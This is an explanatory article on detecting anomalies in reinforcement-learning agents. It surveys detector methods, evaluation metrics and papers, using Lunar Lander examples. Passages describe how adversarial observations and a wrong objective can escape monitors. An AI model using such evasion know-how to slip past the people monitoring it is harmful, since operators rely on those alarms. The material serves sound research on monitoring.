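# Anomaly detection for reinforcement-learning agents, and inverse reinforcement learning as a way to flag deviations

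## What counts as an anomaly in a reinforcement-learning agent, and how is a detector judged?

Anomaly detection for reinforcement-learning agents means monitoring a trained agent for signs that its surroundings, its equipment or its own behaviour have departed from what its operators recorded as normal. Reinforcement learning trains software by trial and error. The agent acts, receives a numerical reward, and over many attempts learns to earn more of it. Much of that training happens in simulators. The agent is then deployed somewhere that differs from the simulator in ways nobody listed beforehand, and its training gives no assurance about how it will behave there. An anomaly detector monitors the data passing between agent and environment and raises an alarm when they stop resembling the normal record, so that a person or a more cautious controller can take over.

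### A simulated lander

Researchers often use Lunar Lander, a small simulation in which a spacecraft must land on a pad. According to the Farama Foundation's *Lunar Lander* documentation, the craft's state consists of eight numbers: its horizontal and vertical position, its speed in each direction, its tilt, its rate of rotation, and two flags that show whether each leg touches the ground. At every step the agent either does nothing or fires the left, main or right engine. The craft starts at the top of the screen with a random push. An attempt, or episode, ends when the craft crashes, leaves the screen or comes to rest.

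The reward rises as the craft gets closer to the pad and slows down, and falls as it tilts. Each leg on the ground adds 10 points. Each frame of engine firing subtracts 0.3 points for the main engine and 0.03 for a side engine. A safe landing adds 100 points and a crash subtracts 100. An episode that totals at least 200 points counts as a solution.

The standard mathematical description of such a task is the Markov decision process (MDP). In *Rethinking Out-of-Distribution Detection for Reinforcement Learning*, Nasvytis, Sandbrink and colleagues (2024) define an MDP by a set of states *S*, a set of actions *A*, a transition function *P*(*s′* | *s*, *a*), which gives the probability that action *a* in state *s* leads to state *s′*, and a reward function *R*(*s*, *a*). The agent tries to maximize the sum of its future rewards, where a discount factor between 0 and 1 gives distant rewards less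 weight. Its policy is the rule that picks an action in each state. A trajectory is the recorded sequence of states, actions and rewards, such as the log of one lander flight. In *OOD-RL-Bench*, a framework for testing detectors, Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew (2026) trained a lander policy for 210,000 steps, until it averaged about 230 points over 30 flights, and then froze it. Their flights last up to 500 steps.

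This description assumes that the transition function never changes. In *Block Contextual MDPs for Continual Learning*, Sodhani, Meier and colleagues (2021) call this assumption unrealistic in many settings, and detectors exist because the function does change.

### What can depart from normal

One kind of anomaly occurs in the observations, when a faulty sensor makes the readings that reach the agent differ from the craft's true state. *OOD-RL-Bench* simulates this by adding random noise to the eight readings, setting some of them to zero, or replacing the current reading with one from up to ten steps earlier.

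The environment's response to actions can change even when every sensor works correctly. Lunar Lander, for example, has settings for gravity and wind. If an agent trained in still air is then tested in wind, the same engine burst moves the lander differently. *OOD-RL-Bench* produces a similar effect by multiplying each step's change in state by a constant factor.

Anomalies can also arise when actions are executed. If an engine sticks, for example, the craft does not do what the policy commanded. An ordinary log records only the command, which makes the fault harder to detect. *Action-Conditioned Transition Irreversibility for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Reinforcement Learning* (Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew, 2026) likewise gives its detectors only the commanded action, so the fault shows up indirectly, as movement that the command does not explain.

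The last thing that can be anomalous is the agent's objective. Suppose somebody loads a policy trained on a reward for saving fuel, with no reward for reaching the pad. The craft lands gently, far to the left of the pad, even though its readings are accurate, gravity is unchanged and the engines respond correctly. *OIL-AD* (2024), a paper on anomalies in sequences of decisions, allows for this case. It attributes anomalous behaviour to unexpected transitions and to anomalous intention, which it models as a different reward function.

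An agent can also pursue the wrong objective without any sign of it in its recorded trajectories. The landing pad is always at coordinates (0, 0), so "land on the pad" and "land at (0, 0)" earn exactly the same reward during training. The pad's position is not among the eight numbers that the agent receives. If somebody moved the pad and changed nothing else, the agent would therefore still fly skilfully to the old spot. Its trajectory would look like every normal one, so a detector would find no anomaly even though the agent had failed the designers' intended objective.

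Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) infers what an agent is trying to achieve by finding a reward function that would explain its observed behaviour. *Rarity-Gated Context Conditioning for Offline Imitation Learning-Based Maritime Anomaly Detection* (2026) summarises IRL-based detection as deriving a policy from the inferred reward and flagging behaviour that departs from it.

### Sensory, semantic and out-of-distribution

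Nasvytis and colleagues classify anomalies by the part of the MDP they affect. A sensory anomaly changes the agent's observations but not the environment's dynamics. A semantic anomaly changes the transition function. The terms come from image classification, where "semantic" refers to the class labels. Reinforcement learning has no labels, so "semantic" refers to the dynamics instead. Both kinds can occur together. In their example, ice from a hailstorm degrades a self-driving car's camera image and makes the road slippery.

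Under these definitions, a stuck engine is a semantic anomaly if *a* denotes the command, because the same command now leads to different states. A changed objective fits neither category because it alters the policy, which is not part of the MDP.

A narrower definition applies to single steps. Prashant, Easwaran and colleagues (2025), in *Guaranteeing Out-Of-Distribution Detection in Deep RL via Transition Estimation*, call a transition out-of-distribution (OOD) if its probability in deployment differs from its probability in training. No detector can apply this definition directly, because it observes individual transitions, not their probabilities in deployment. The researchers instead estimate how likely the observed next state was under the training dynamics and treat an unlikely one as OOD.

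That substitution can miss anomalies that appear only across several steps. For example, a lander trained in small random gusts might meet a breeze that pushes it left at every step, no harder than the gusts did. Each transition is ordinary, but the sequence is unusual. Nasvytis and colleagues built similar test cases, in which the noise stays the same size throughout the episode but starts to correlate from one step to the next.

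Earlier studies did not agree on what out-of-distribution (OOD) means for an acting agent, as Prashant and colleagues point out. In 2021, Danesh and Fern included corrupted sensors in "out-of-distribution dynamics". In 2023, Haider and colleagues reserved OOD for severe changes to the MDP that alter how the system works. Nasvytis and colleagues object that this leaves no term for detecting sensor faults, which much of the earlier work had studied, and they group both sensor faults and changes to the MDP under "generalized OOD detection". Prashant and colleagues also count an agent as OOD when it reaches a state it encountered too rarely in training, even if the environment has not changed.

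The differences affect which alarms count as correct. Suppose the lander's random push carries it into a region it never visited in training, while its sensors, gravity and engines are all normal. Prashant and colleagues would count an alarm there as correct. Nasvytis and colleagues would count it as false, because by their definitions nobody has perturbed anything. Two papers could therefore score the same detector differently on the same flight. Mittag and colleagues, in their study of transition irreversibility, use the term OOD most broadly, applying it whenever any component of the loop between agent and environment diverges from training.

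### Why a strange flight is harder to spot than a strange picture

An agent's actions affect its later inputs, whereas an image classifier's labels have no influence on the images it receives next. Suppose the lander's left engine sticks for a few steps and then recovers. The craft has tilted, so the policy fires a different engine than it otherwise would have, which changes the craft's speed and therefore the policy's next choice. Every later reading differs from what it would have been, even long after the fault has ended. Many of those readings are individually plausible, so a detector that checks them one at a time may miss the problem.

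Müller, Illium and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Anomaly Detection in Reinforcement Learning*, base their argument on this difference. An agent in unfamiliar surroundings can cause one anomaly after another through its own actions. In their example, an agent drives over a shelf that somebody has moved, and products fall off, block the way and damage the agent. They also argue that most existing studies did ordinary pattern recognition and used reinforcement learning only as a source of data. One study added noise to observations, or swapped in observations from another environment, and scored each observation separately. Another turned the image upside down. They argue that a standard vision model would very likely have detected these changes without any information about what the agent was doing.

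Instead, they frame the task as telling whether the agent is acting in a familiar or an unfamiliar context. They use the block contextual MDP of Sodhani and colleagues, in which a hidden context *c* determines the state space and the transition function and may change in the middle of an episode. Normal and anomalous contexts do not overlap, and the detector needs a function *p* that gives every normal context a higher value than every anomalous one. Because the context is hidden, the detector has to infer it from the data. They also want detectors that work without rewards, because outside a simulator there is often nobody to compute them. This rules out the easiest check on the lander, seeing whether its score has dropped.

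Müller and colleagues also see a conflict between detection and robustness. Engineers make an agent robust by training it to ignore whatever is irrelevant to its task. A car trained only to drive from one town to another may therefore ignore signs of a forest fire beside the motorway, which its operator would want to know about. They leave the boundary between small changes and anomalies to domain knowledge. They add that an anomaly isn't necessarily dangerous. Whether it is depends on what safety means for the particular agent, and an anomaly has to be detected before anyone can make that judgement.

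Their short position paper has no experiments, so it shows that the early tests were easy but not that detectors fail on hard ones. Its complaint still applies, though. *OOD-RL-Bench* applies engine faults and altered dynamics during live flights, so they affect what happens next, but it adds sensor faults to the recording afterwards. A real lander with a noisy sensor would act on the noise. The actions in the edited recording don't change, so it lacks the feedback that distinguishes this problem from image recognition.

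### Scores, thresholds and delays

A detector gives each step of a trajectory an anomaly score, which is higher when there is more evidence that something is wrong. It raises an alarm when the score reaches a threshold. Researchers normally set the threshold using clean data because examples of real anomalies are scarce. In the irreversibility study, Mittag and colleagues set it for nearly all their detectors at the 95th percentile of scores from undisturbed runs, so about 5% of normal timesteps raise a false alarm, or about 25 steps in an undisturbed 500-step flight.

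Four counts describe a detector's results at a given threshold: anomalies caught, anomalies missed, normal cases flagged and normal cases not flagged. Three rates are calculated from these counts.

- Recall is the share of anomalies that the detector catches.
- The false-positive rate is the share of normal cases that raise an alarm.
- Precision is the share of alarms that are right.

Lowering the threshold raises both recall and the false-positive rate. To compare detectors without choosing a threshold, most papers report the AUROC, the area under the curve that plots recall against false-positive rate. It equals the chance that a randomly chosen anomalous case scores higher than a randomly chosen normal one, so random guessing gets 0.5 and a perfect detector gets 1.0. Some papers also report the false-positive rate at 95% recall. This is the share of normal cases a detector flags when its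 threshold is low enough to catch 95% of the anomalous ones, and it is about 95% for random guessing.

AUROC figures need careful interpretation. Nasvytis and colleagues report the larger of the AUROC and one minus the AUROC, so their figures cannot fall below 0.5, even for a detector that ranks cases backwards. Scores may also drift upwards during a healthy flight, so *OOD-RL-Bench* compares each score with that of an undisturbed twin run at the same timestep (matched-time evaluation). An AUROC also contains no decision rule, so it does not measure when a detector would raise an alarm.

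Detection delay is the number of steps between the start of an anomaly and the first alarm. A detector can have a high AUROC and still a long delay. Of the eight detectors that Mittag and colleagues ran on the lander in *OOD-RL-Bench*, the one with the best average AUROC, 0.874, had an average delay of 272 steps out of a possible 334. Its threshold was the highest score seen on held-out normal data, and anomalous scores seldom reached it. A detector with a slightly lower AUROC, 0.839, had an average delay of 49 steps. When a detector never raises an alarm, the benchmark records the remaining length of the episode as the delay, so these averages combine late alarms with missed anomalies.

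A short detection delay can also be misleading. If 5% of normal steps raise an alarm and those alarms fall at random, the next alarm will come after about 20 steps on average, whether or not there is a fault. A delay is therefore hard to interpret without the false-positive rate.

### How many alarms are right

An operator who hears an alarm wants to know the chance that it is genuine, which is the precision. It depends on the detector and also on the base rate, the share of all cases that are anomalous. Take *N* cases. The anomalous ones number *N* × base rate, and the detector catches a share of them equal to its recall. The normal ones number *N* × (1 − base rate), and it wrongly flags a share equal to its false-positive rate. Divide the right alarms by all alarms and *N* cancels:

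precision = (recall × base rate) / (recall × base rate + false-positive rate × (1 − base rate))

With recall fixed at 95%, the formula gives these values:

| Base rate | Precision at a 5% false-positive rate | Precision at a 1% false-positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 95% | 99% |
| 10% | 68% | 91% |
| 1% | 16% | 49% |
| 0.1% | 1.9% | 8.7% |

Within each column of the table, the detector stays the same and only the base rate of anomalies changes. At one anomaly in a thousand, about 98 of every 100 alarms are false, even for a detector that looks excellent in the first row. The AUROC doesn't reflect this change because it doesn't depend on how common anomalies are. Benchmarks use base rates like those near the top of the table. Matched-time evaluation pairs every anomalous score with a normal one, which fixes the base rate at 50%, and Nasvytis and colleagues start their anomalies at random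 moments so that the two classes balance on average. Precision measured in such tests will not carry over to an agent that rarely encounters a fault.

By the same formula, at least half of all alarms are right only if the false-positive rate is no higher than recall × base rate / (1 − base rate). With 95% recall and one anomaly in a thousand cases, that limit is just under 0.1%, about a fiftieth of the 5% setting.

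The burden of false alarms also depends on whether they are counted by timestep or by flight. A detector that wrongly flags 5% of timesteps can interrupt far more than 5% of healthy flights, since one false alarm is enough to interrupt a flight. Nasvytis and colleagues set the threshold for DEXTER+C, their detector's alarm rule, with a target of flagging 1% of anomaly-free episodes. Müller and colleagues list few false alarms and a short delay among their requirements for future work. One reason they give for limiting false alarms is alert fatigue, in which people who hear too many stop responding to them.

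## How can a detector tell that observations are unfamiliar or have been tampered with?

The simplest detectors check one observation at a time. They compare the lander's eight current readings with those from normal flights, without using earlier observations, the policy's actions or what happened next. Such a detector can raise an alarm on the first bad reading, but it can miss a false reading that looks normal. For example, if the height sensor sticks at a value that the craft passes on every flight, that value alone will not look unusual.

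Nor is it enough to check that each reading stays within its usual range, because readings that are normal separately can be abnormal together.

### Distance from the normal record

Suppose that on normal flights the lander descends fast when it is high and slowly when it is near the ground. Height and descent speed are each rescaled to have an average of 0 and a variance of 1, and their correlation is 0.9. The point (1, 1) then represents a lander that is somewhat higher than average and descending somewhat faster than average, while (1, −1) represents one at the same height that is descending somewhat more slowly than average. Neither the height nor the speed is unusual on its own at either point, and both points are the same straight-line distance from the average.

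Mahalanobis distance tells them apart by taking the correlation into account. Its square is

*d*²(*x*) = (*x* − *μ*)ᵀ *Σ*⁻¹ (*x* − *μ*)

where *μ* is the average of the normal data and *Σ* is their covariance matrix, which holds the variance of each reading and the extent to which each pair of readings varies together. For two rescaled readings with correlation *ρ*, the formula reduces to

*d*² = (*x*₁² − 2*ρx*₁*x*₂ + *x*₂²) / (1 − *ρ*²)

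With *ρ* = 0.9, the point (1, 1) has a squared distance of 0.2 / 0.19, or about 1.05, and the point (1, −1) has a squared distance of 3.8 / 0.19, or 20. If the normal data follow a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution, 5% of normal points exceed 5.99 and about one in 22,000 exceeds 20. A threshold of 5.99 therefore passes the first craft and flags the second. The point (−1, 1), a craft that is low and falling fast, also scores 20, even though it is about to crash and the craft at (1, −1) is only slow.

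The method assumes that normal data form a single oval cloud around their average. For example, suppose an agent steers around a rock, passing it one metre to the left on half of its runs and one metre to the right on the other half. Its average sideways position is 0 and the variance is 1, so every recorded pass has a squared distance of 1. Position 0, where the rock is, has a squared distance of 0, which is the most normal score possible.

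### When normal data do not form one cloud

Kernel density estimation drops the assumption of a single cloud. It places a small bump on every recorded observation and adds the bumps up, so that the estimate is high wherever there are many recorded observations nearby:

*p*(*x*) = (1/*n*) Σᵢ *K*ₕ(*x* − *x*ᵢ)

Here *n* is the number of recorded observations, *K*ₕ is usually a Gaussian bump of width *h*, and the anomaly score is −log *p*(*x*). With a width of 0.25 metres, the estimated density at the rock is about 1,500 times lower than at a recorded pass, so the detector correctly scores the rock as more anomalous. With a width of 2 metres, the two bumps merge and the density at the rock is about 10% *higher* than at a recorded pass, so the detector wrongly scores the recorded pass as more anomalous. The ranking depends on the width, which somebody has to choose, normally without any examples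 of anomalies to check it against.

The method also needs recorded observations close to every normal point, which becomes impossible as the number of readings grows. Dividing each of the lander's eight readings into ten intervals produces 100 million combinations. Distances also become less informative. In a two-dimensional Gaussian cloud, the standard deviation of the squared distance between two random points equals its mean. In 512 dimensions, it is only about 6% of the mean, so every recorded observation is roughly equally far from the new one.

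An autoencoder works better when an observation contains many readings. It consists of two neural networks. The encoder *E* compresses an observation *x* into a few numbers, and the decoder *D* turns those numbers back into an approximation of *x*. Engineers train both networks on normal data only and use the reconstruction error, ‖*x* − *D*(*E*(*x*))‖², as the anomaly score. They assume that networks trained to rebuild normal observations will rebuild abnormal ones badly.

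That does not always hold, as the lander's two correlated readings show. The best linear autoencoder that compresses them into a single number keeps the position along the diagonal where height and speed rise together. It rebuilds (1, 1) perfectly and turns (1, −1) into (0, 0), an error of 2, so it separates these points correctly. But it also perfectly rebuilds (10, 10), which represents a craft ten standard deviations too high and falling ten standard deviations too fast. The Mahalanobis formula, by contrast, gives that point a squared distance of about 105. Larger, nonlinear autoencoders have the same weakness, but less predictably, and those with more capacity can accurately rebuild more abnormal inputs.

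### Measuring distance inside the policy network

A video-game agent receives images of thousands of pixels, and a harmless movement of one figure on the screen changes many of them at once. *A Distance-Based Anomaly Detection Framework for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2024) applies Mahalanobis distance to a network's features rather than to raw pixels. Its method, MDX, groups normal states by the action the policy chose and fits a separate Gaussian distribution to each group. An observation counts as an outlier if its features lie too far from these distributions. The paper's earlier version, *A Simple Unified Framework for Anomaly Detection in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), takes the features from the penultimate layer, the last one before the output.

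The choice of layer determines what the detector can find. The penultimate layer holds everything that influences the choice of action, and a detector that reads it gets this summary without a second network. But the layer may hold little else, so if training has taught the network to ignore the forest fire beside the motorway, the fire hardly changes the features and the distance stays small. The conflict between robustness and detection that Müller and colleagues describe therefore applies directly to this detector.

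Splitting the data by action relaxes the assumption of one cloud, since an agent that steers left on some runs and right on others now has a cloud for each. It also leaves fewer data for each estimate. A layer with 512 features has a covariance matrix with 131,328 distinct entries, which must be estimated from only the states in which the policy chose a particular action. If the policy rarely takes that action, there may not be enough states. Errors can have large effects because the formula uses the inverse of the matrix. If the estimated variance in some direction is a hundredth of its true value, that direction counts a hundred times too much. *Out-of-distribution Detection in High-dimensional Data Using Mahalanobis Distance* (2022) reports that simple Euclidean distance, which ignores correlations, does better on some benchmarks. It is also unclear how much the split helps, since in image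 classification a simpler score that ignores the class labels has proved about as effective in most cases.

The "normal" record may also contain unnoticed anomalies, which can distort the estimated mean and variance enough to hide new ones. Suppose 95 normal values have an average of 0 and a variance of 1, and five faulty values of 20 are added. The average rises to 1 and the variance to about 20. A new value of 5 should have a squared distance of 25, far above the 5% threshold of 3.84 for a single reading. With the contaminated estimates, its squared distance is only 0.8, so the detector doesn't flag it.

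In their 2021 paper, Zhang and colleagues counter this with a robust version of the distance. They use the minimum covariance determinant, a standard statistical method that searches for the most compact subset of the data of a given size and estimates the average and covariance from that subset alone. In the example, any compact subset of 75 values would leave out the five at 20. The estimate then needs rescaling because a compact subset understates the true spread. Leaving out data protects the estimate only while the contaminated share is smaller than the share left out. The method also cannot distinguish rare faults from rare but healthy states. A lander's legs touch the ground only in the last moments of a flight, so a robust estimate might discard those states and then flag every touchdown.

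In the 2021 version, Zhang and colleagues tested the detector on agents playing Atari games. They varied the share of contaminated data and reported accuracy separately for three kinds of abnormal state: random outliers, deliberately altered (adversarial) states, and out-of-distribution (OOD) states from a different game. They concluded that the detector is effective, but states from another game are the kind of easy anomaly that Müller and colleagues criticise.

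The 2024 version extends the tests to classic control tasks and simulated driving and pays more attention to the threshold. Under the Gaussian assumption, squared distances follow a known distribution (the chi-squared distribution, which also produced the 5.99 above), so an engineer can choose a false-positive rate and calculate the threshold that yields it. Neural-network features need not be Gaussian, however, and so Zhang and colleagues add a version based on conformal inference, which needs no assumption about the shape of the data. It ranks a new score among *n* scores from held-out normal data:

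*p*-value = (1 + number of held-out scores at least as high) / (*n* + 1)

Raising an alarm whenever this value is 5% or less keeps the false-positive rate at or below 5%, whatever the distribution. Lower rates require more held-out scores, since 99 scores give a smallest possible value of 1%, and the 0.1% rate an operator would want for rare faults takes at least 999. The guarantee holds only if the new case and the held-out cases are interchangeable, as if somebody had shuffled them. Consecutive frames of one game are nearly identical, so a thousand frames from two games support the guarantee much less well than a thousand frames from a thousand games.

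### The agent's own uncertainty

Another approach asks how certain the agent's network is about its output. Many policies give a probability for each action, and the entropy of those probabilities measures how undecided the policy is:

*H*(*s*) = −Σₐ *π*(*a* | *s*) ln *π*(*a* | *s*)

Here *π*(*a* | *s*) is the probability of action *a* in state *s*. If the lander's policy gives all four actions an equal chance, the entropy is ln 4, about 1.39. If it gives one action 97% and the others 1% each, the entropy is 0.17. *Policy Entropy for Out-of-Distribution Classification* (2020) uses this entropy to classify states as familiar or unfamiliar. The detector adds almost no computation, because the policy already computes the probabilities.

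An entropy detector assumes that a trained policy strongly favours one action in familiar states and spreads its probability across several in unfamiliar ones. But a healthy policy also has high entropy in a familiar state where two actions are equally good. The opposite failure is more serious, because a network can be very confident about inputs unlike any in its training data. Suppose the policy's raw scores for four actions are 2, 0, 0 and 0, which softmax converts to a 71% probability for the first action. A fault then multiplies every sensor reading by five. In an idealised network whose outputs grow in proportion to its inputs, the scores become 10, 0, 0 and 0, and the first action's probability rises above 99.9%. The entropy drops from 0.92 to nearly zero, so the detector rates the corrupted reading as more normal than the correct one. Müller and colleagues criticise methods that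 score each observation separately, including policy entropy.

Disagreement among several estimates gives a different measure of uncertainty. In value-based reinforcement learning, a network predicts how much future reward each action will bring, and the agent takes the action with the highest prediction. Sedlmeier, Gabor and colleagues (2019), in *Uncertainty-Based Out-of-Distribution Detection in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, obtained several predictions for the same state and action and used their variance as the anomaly score:

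Var(*y*) ≈ (1/*T*) Σₜ *y*ₜ² − ((1/*T*) Σₜ *y*ₜ)²

where *y*₁ to *y*_T are the predictions. If five estimates of the future reward are 89, 90, 90, 90 and 91, the variance is 0.4. If they are 60, 75, 80, 95 and 110, it is 294.

The variance is meant to capture epistemic uncertainty, which comes from a lack of data and shrinks as data accumulate. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from chance in the environment, such as random gusts, and more data does not remove it. Sedlmeier and colleagues rely on an earlier result that epistemic uncertainty is roughly inversely proportional to the density of the training data. Where that holds, high variance indicates a kind of state that was rare in training.

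They compared two ways of getting several predictions. Dropout switches off a random selection of neurons on each pass through the network, and they made ten passes per state. The bootstrap method gives one network ten separate output heads and trains each head on its own random selection of about a fifth of the data. Nothing in training makes the heads' predictions agree on states that none of them was trained on. They also tested a refined version of dropout, which learned the dropout rate for each layer instead of fixing it in advance, and a refined version of the bootstrap method, which added the output of a fixed random network to each head's prediction.

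The agent learned to find its way through a grid 12 squares wide and 4 high, with a wall between the two halves. In training it started at a random place in the left half and had to reach a target in the right half. It lost 1 point for each step and earned 100 for reaching the target. The test swapped the two sides, putting the agent in states it had never met. With the bootstrap heads, uncertainty was higher in the swapped grid than in the original at every stage of training, and the random network widened the gap. Dropout was unreliable. Its uncertainty was sometimes higher in the swapped grid early on, but the order later reversed. Uncertainty also didn't fall consistently as the agent gathered data, either in the basic version or in the one with learned dropout rates. For the basic version, Sedlmeier and colleagues cite an explanation from earlier research that the random variation dropout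 produces does not narrow as observations accumulate. They had expected the learned dropout rates to fix this, and they leave open whether the problem is the method or their particular environment.

The experiment shows that average uncertainty differs between the two grids, but not how often a single state would raise a correct alarm, because Sedlmeier and colleagues averaged over whole episodes and over 30 runs. The target was never in the left half during training and always is in the test, so a one-line rule about its position would have caught every case. The method can also miss unfamiliar states because the bootstrap heads share their earlier layers. If those layers discard the difference between two states, each of the ten heads will make the same prediction for both.

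Sedlmeier and colleagues had to build their own grid because the field had no standard environments for producing unfamiliar states on demand. Mohammed and Valdenegro-Toro (2021) set out to supply some in *Benchmark for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. They altered the physical parameters of standard simulations with non-image observations, and corrupted the images in visual ones. They then compared three uncertainty methods, including ensembles, which measure disagreement among separately trained networks. Ensembles detected unfamiliar conditions best, and their performance varied least across environments. This agrees with the result from the grid, in more varied settings.

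The two kinds of alteration, however, test different abilities. A corrupted image is itself abnormal, but changed gravity does not appear in any single reading. A detector that scores one observation at a time can therefore react only after the new gravity has carried the craft somewhere unusual, which may never happen if a good policy compensates.

### Unfamiliar actions in offline training

Detectors of this type are also useful before deployment. In offline reinforcement learning, an agent learns from a fixed set of recorded trajectories and cannot test actions itself. The data show only the results of actions that were taken, so the value network has to estimate the value of all other actions. These estimates are often too high, and the policy then favours the overestimated actions. Many training methods therefore penalise every action that is missing from the data, which also discourages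 actions that would have been an improvement.

Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Penalization*, propose a more selective method called DOSER. It uses diffusion models, networks trained to remove random noise from data. To score an action, DOSER adds noise to it, asks the network for the clean original, and measures how far the answer lies from the true action:

score(*s*, *a*) = ‖*a* − *D*(*a* + *σε*, *s*)‖

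Here *D* is the denoising network, *σ* is the amount of noise and *ε* is a random draw from a Gaussian distribution. The network has learned to move noisy actions towards those in the data, so it restores a familiar action well but moves an unfamiliar one away from its original value. A second diffusion model scores states in the same way. DOSER sets each threshold at a chosen percentile of the scores on the training data.

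Suppose the agent at the rock can steer left (−1), steer right (+1) or drive straight on (0), and the data contain only −1 and +1. Wang and colleagues object that Gaussian models and the autoencoders common in offline learning tend to average such alternatives, which here would make a collision look normal. With noise of 0.3, an ideal denoiser restores both recorded actions almost perfectly, while driving straight on gets an average score of about 0.84. Noise of 3.0 hides the difference between left and right, so the denoiser returns something close to 0 whatever it receives. Driving straight on then scores about 0.25 and the recorded actions about 0.90, which wrongly makes the recorded actions look more unusual. DOSER draws the noise level at random from the range used in training, and Wang and colleagues find that evaluating the error at several levels is more robust than using one fixed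 level.

During training, DOSER gives a bonus to unfamiliar actions that it judges beneficial and pushes the estimated value of the others down towards the lowest that the task allows. To judge an action, it predicts the next state with a learned transition model. The action counts as beneficial if that state is familiar and has at least as high an estimated value as the state that would follow the best familiar action, which is the highest-valued of ten actions sampled from the behaviour model. An error in the transition model or the value network can therefore cause DOSER to give a dangerous action a bonus, even if the detector has correctly identified it as unfamiliar.

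Wang and colleagues compared the diffusion score with ensembles, dropout and an autoencoder on a one-dimensional navigation task, using one dataset from an expert and another from a mediocre policy. On D4RL, a standard collection of offline datasets, they report results that match or beat earlier methods, with the clearest gains on data from poor policies. Those results measure the reward the trained agent earns, which depends on the bonus and the penalty as well as the detector, so they are not a detection rate. An operator could run the state score on live observations because it doesn't take an action as input, but DOSER uses it only during training.

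### Deliberate tampering

An adversarial observation is one that somebody has altered to make the policy choose a bad action. The alteration can be too small for a person to notice. Because it is not random, a detector's recall on sensor noise does not predict its recall on attacks, and even recall on one attack is a poor predictor of recall on a different one.

Small changes to pixels barely affect a distance measured in pixels. Penultimate-layer features are more promising, because the network chooses its action from them alone. Any alteration that changes the action must therefore change these features too, however little it changes the image. Experiments have to show whether the change is large enough to pass the threshold. Zhang and colleagues' separate tests on adversarial states are useful for this, because an average over all three kinds of outlier could hide a weakness against deliberate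 attacks. An attacker who keeps the observations plausible is harder to detect. In image classification, nearly all the detectors that researchers had hardened against small alterations did worse than guessing under stronger attacks.

Other defences compare each observation with a prediction of it. *Detecting Attacks against Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies*, which also proposes its own detector, describes several. Lin and colleagues use a model to predict the next image, then compare the policy's action probabilities on the predicted image with those on the image that arrives. Suppose the policy would steer left with 90% probability on the predicted image but only 10% on the actual one. If the prediction is accurate, either something unexpected has happened in the environment or somebody has altered the image, and both deserve an alarm. A poor model would produce the same disagreement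 on a normal run.

Van Wyk and colleagues examine how one state follows another to detect hardware faults and non-adversarial cyberattacks on sensors. Mustafa and colleagues also use these state transitions to detect both faults and adversarial attacks in wireless sensors. *Detecting Attacks against Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies* argues that these approaches require the agent to know the full state of the environment. A single camera frame does not provide the full state, because it shows where things are but not how fast they are moving.

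## How can a detector tell that the environment has changed?

Suppose the lander's main engine loses 30% of its thrust halfway through a flight. A good policy compensates by firing the engine more often, so the craft descends at roughly its usual speed and tilt. Every combination of readings also occurs on normal flights, so a detector that checks single observations finds nothing unusual, whether it uses Mahalanobis distance or any other measure. A detector has to compare what the policy commanded with what the craft did next to find the fault.

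Suppose that in the normal record, one burst of the main engine changes the vertical speed by an average of 0.10 units, with a standard deviation of 0.01. The weakened engine changes it by only 0.07. The resulting speed is not unusual in itself, but the change is three standard deviations below what that command normally produces in that state.

### Scoring the outcome of an action

A transition model automates this comparison. Engineers record a trained agent in its normal environment and fit a network *f* that predicts the next state from the current state and action. The simplest anomaly score is the squared prediction error:

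score = ‖*s*ₜ₊₁ − *f*(*s*ₜ, *a*ₜ)‖²

Nobody has to write down the physics or supply examples of faults. But some healthy steps are harder to predict than others. When the lander's legs hit the ground, they may bounce or hold. The standard deviation of the next vertical speed might then be 0.05 instead of 0.01, so an error of 0.03 would be unremarkable.

A probabilistic model handles this by predicting a mean *μ* and a standard deviation *σ* for each reading. The score can then be the negative logarithm of the likelihood of the actual outcome:

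−log *p*(*s*ₜ₊₁ | *s*ₜ, *a*ₜ) = (*s*ₜ₊₁ − *μ*)² / (2*σ*²) + ln *σ* + constant

The first term is 4.5 for an error of 0.03 in mid-flight but only 0.18 for the same error at touchdown. The second term partly undoes this correction because it is larger where outcomes are more uncertain. Without the constant, a healthy touchdown with an error of one standard deviation scores about −2.5, and a mid-flight error of two standard deviations scores about −2.6. A threshold high enough to avoid flagging healthy touchdowns will therefore miss the mid-flight error.

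### The first shared test tasks

Many of the tests in this field go back to Danesh and Fern's *Out-of-Distribution Dynamics Detection* (2021). They trained a policy for each of seven simulated tasks, including Lunar Lander and several walking robots. They then recorded 10,000 normal trajectories per task and 1,000 for each combination of task and fault. Each fault begins at a random moment and lasts until the end of the trajectory.

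Four of the eight faults affect sensors: random noise, readings stuck at zero, readings multiplied by a constant, and slowly growing drift. The policy receives the corrupted readings, so the agent reacts to them. *OOD-RL-Bench* loses this feedback because it edits sensor faults into finished recordings. The other four faults change the dynamics: wind from the left, wind from the right, altered gravity, and altered parts such as weaker engines. Danesh and Fern kept the faults mild because a crash is trivial to detect. For example, the lander's gravity varies only between 9 and 10 (normally 9.8).

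Their main detector is an ensemble of five recurrent networks, which carry a memory of earlier steps. Each network produces eight samples of a future observation, and the anomaly score is the average absolute distance between the samples and the actual observation. Memory improved detection considerably. On Acrobot, where the agent swings up a two-part pendulum, it raised the AUROC from 0.78 to 0.89.

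Dynamics faults were harder to detect than sensor faults in every task. Averaged over four types of prediction model, the AUROC was between 0.92 and 0.96 for sensor faults and between 0.77 and 0.83 for dynamics faults. Part of the reason may be that the recurrent networks predict each reading from earlier readings without taking the agent's actions as input, so they cannot be used to check whether a burst from the lander's engine had its usual effect. On the lander, dynamics faults were also more damaging. The policy's average score fell from 213.5 to between 81 and 118 under dynamics faults, and to between 124 and 186 under sensor faults.

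Danesh and Fern also varied how far ahead the models predict. Predicting one step ahead worked best for most faults, but slow sensor drift was much easier to detect with predictions 10 or 20 steps ahead, because its effect has time to build up. However, predicting further ahead delays detection by at least the length of the prediction horizon.

They describe the false alarms, at around 10% of normal time points, as far too frequent for practical use. On the lander's dynamics faults, the recurrent detector raised its first alarm after 6.7 steps on average, and it raised false alarms on 8% of normal steps. Random false alarms at that rate would produce a first alarm after about 12 steps on average, even without a fault.

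### PEDM, step by step

*Out-of-Distribution Detection for Reinforcement Learning Agents with Probabilistic Dynamics Models* (Haider, Roscher and colleagues, 2023) introduces the probabilistic ensemble dynamics model (PEDM), which does take the action as input.

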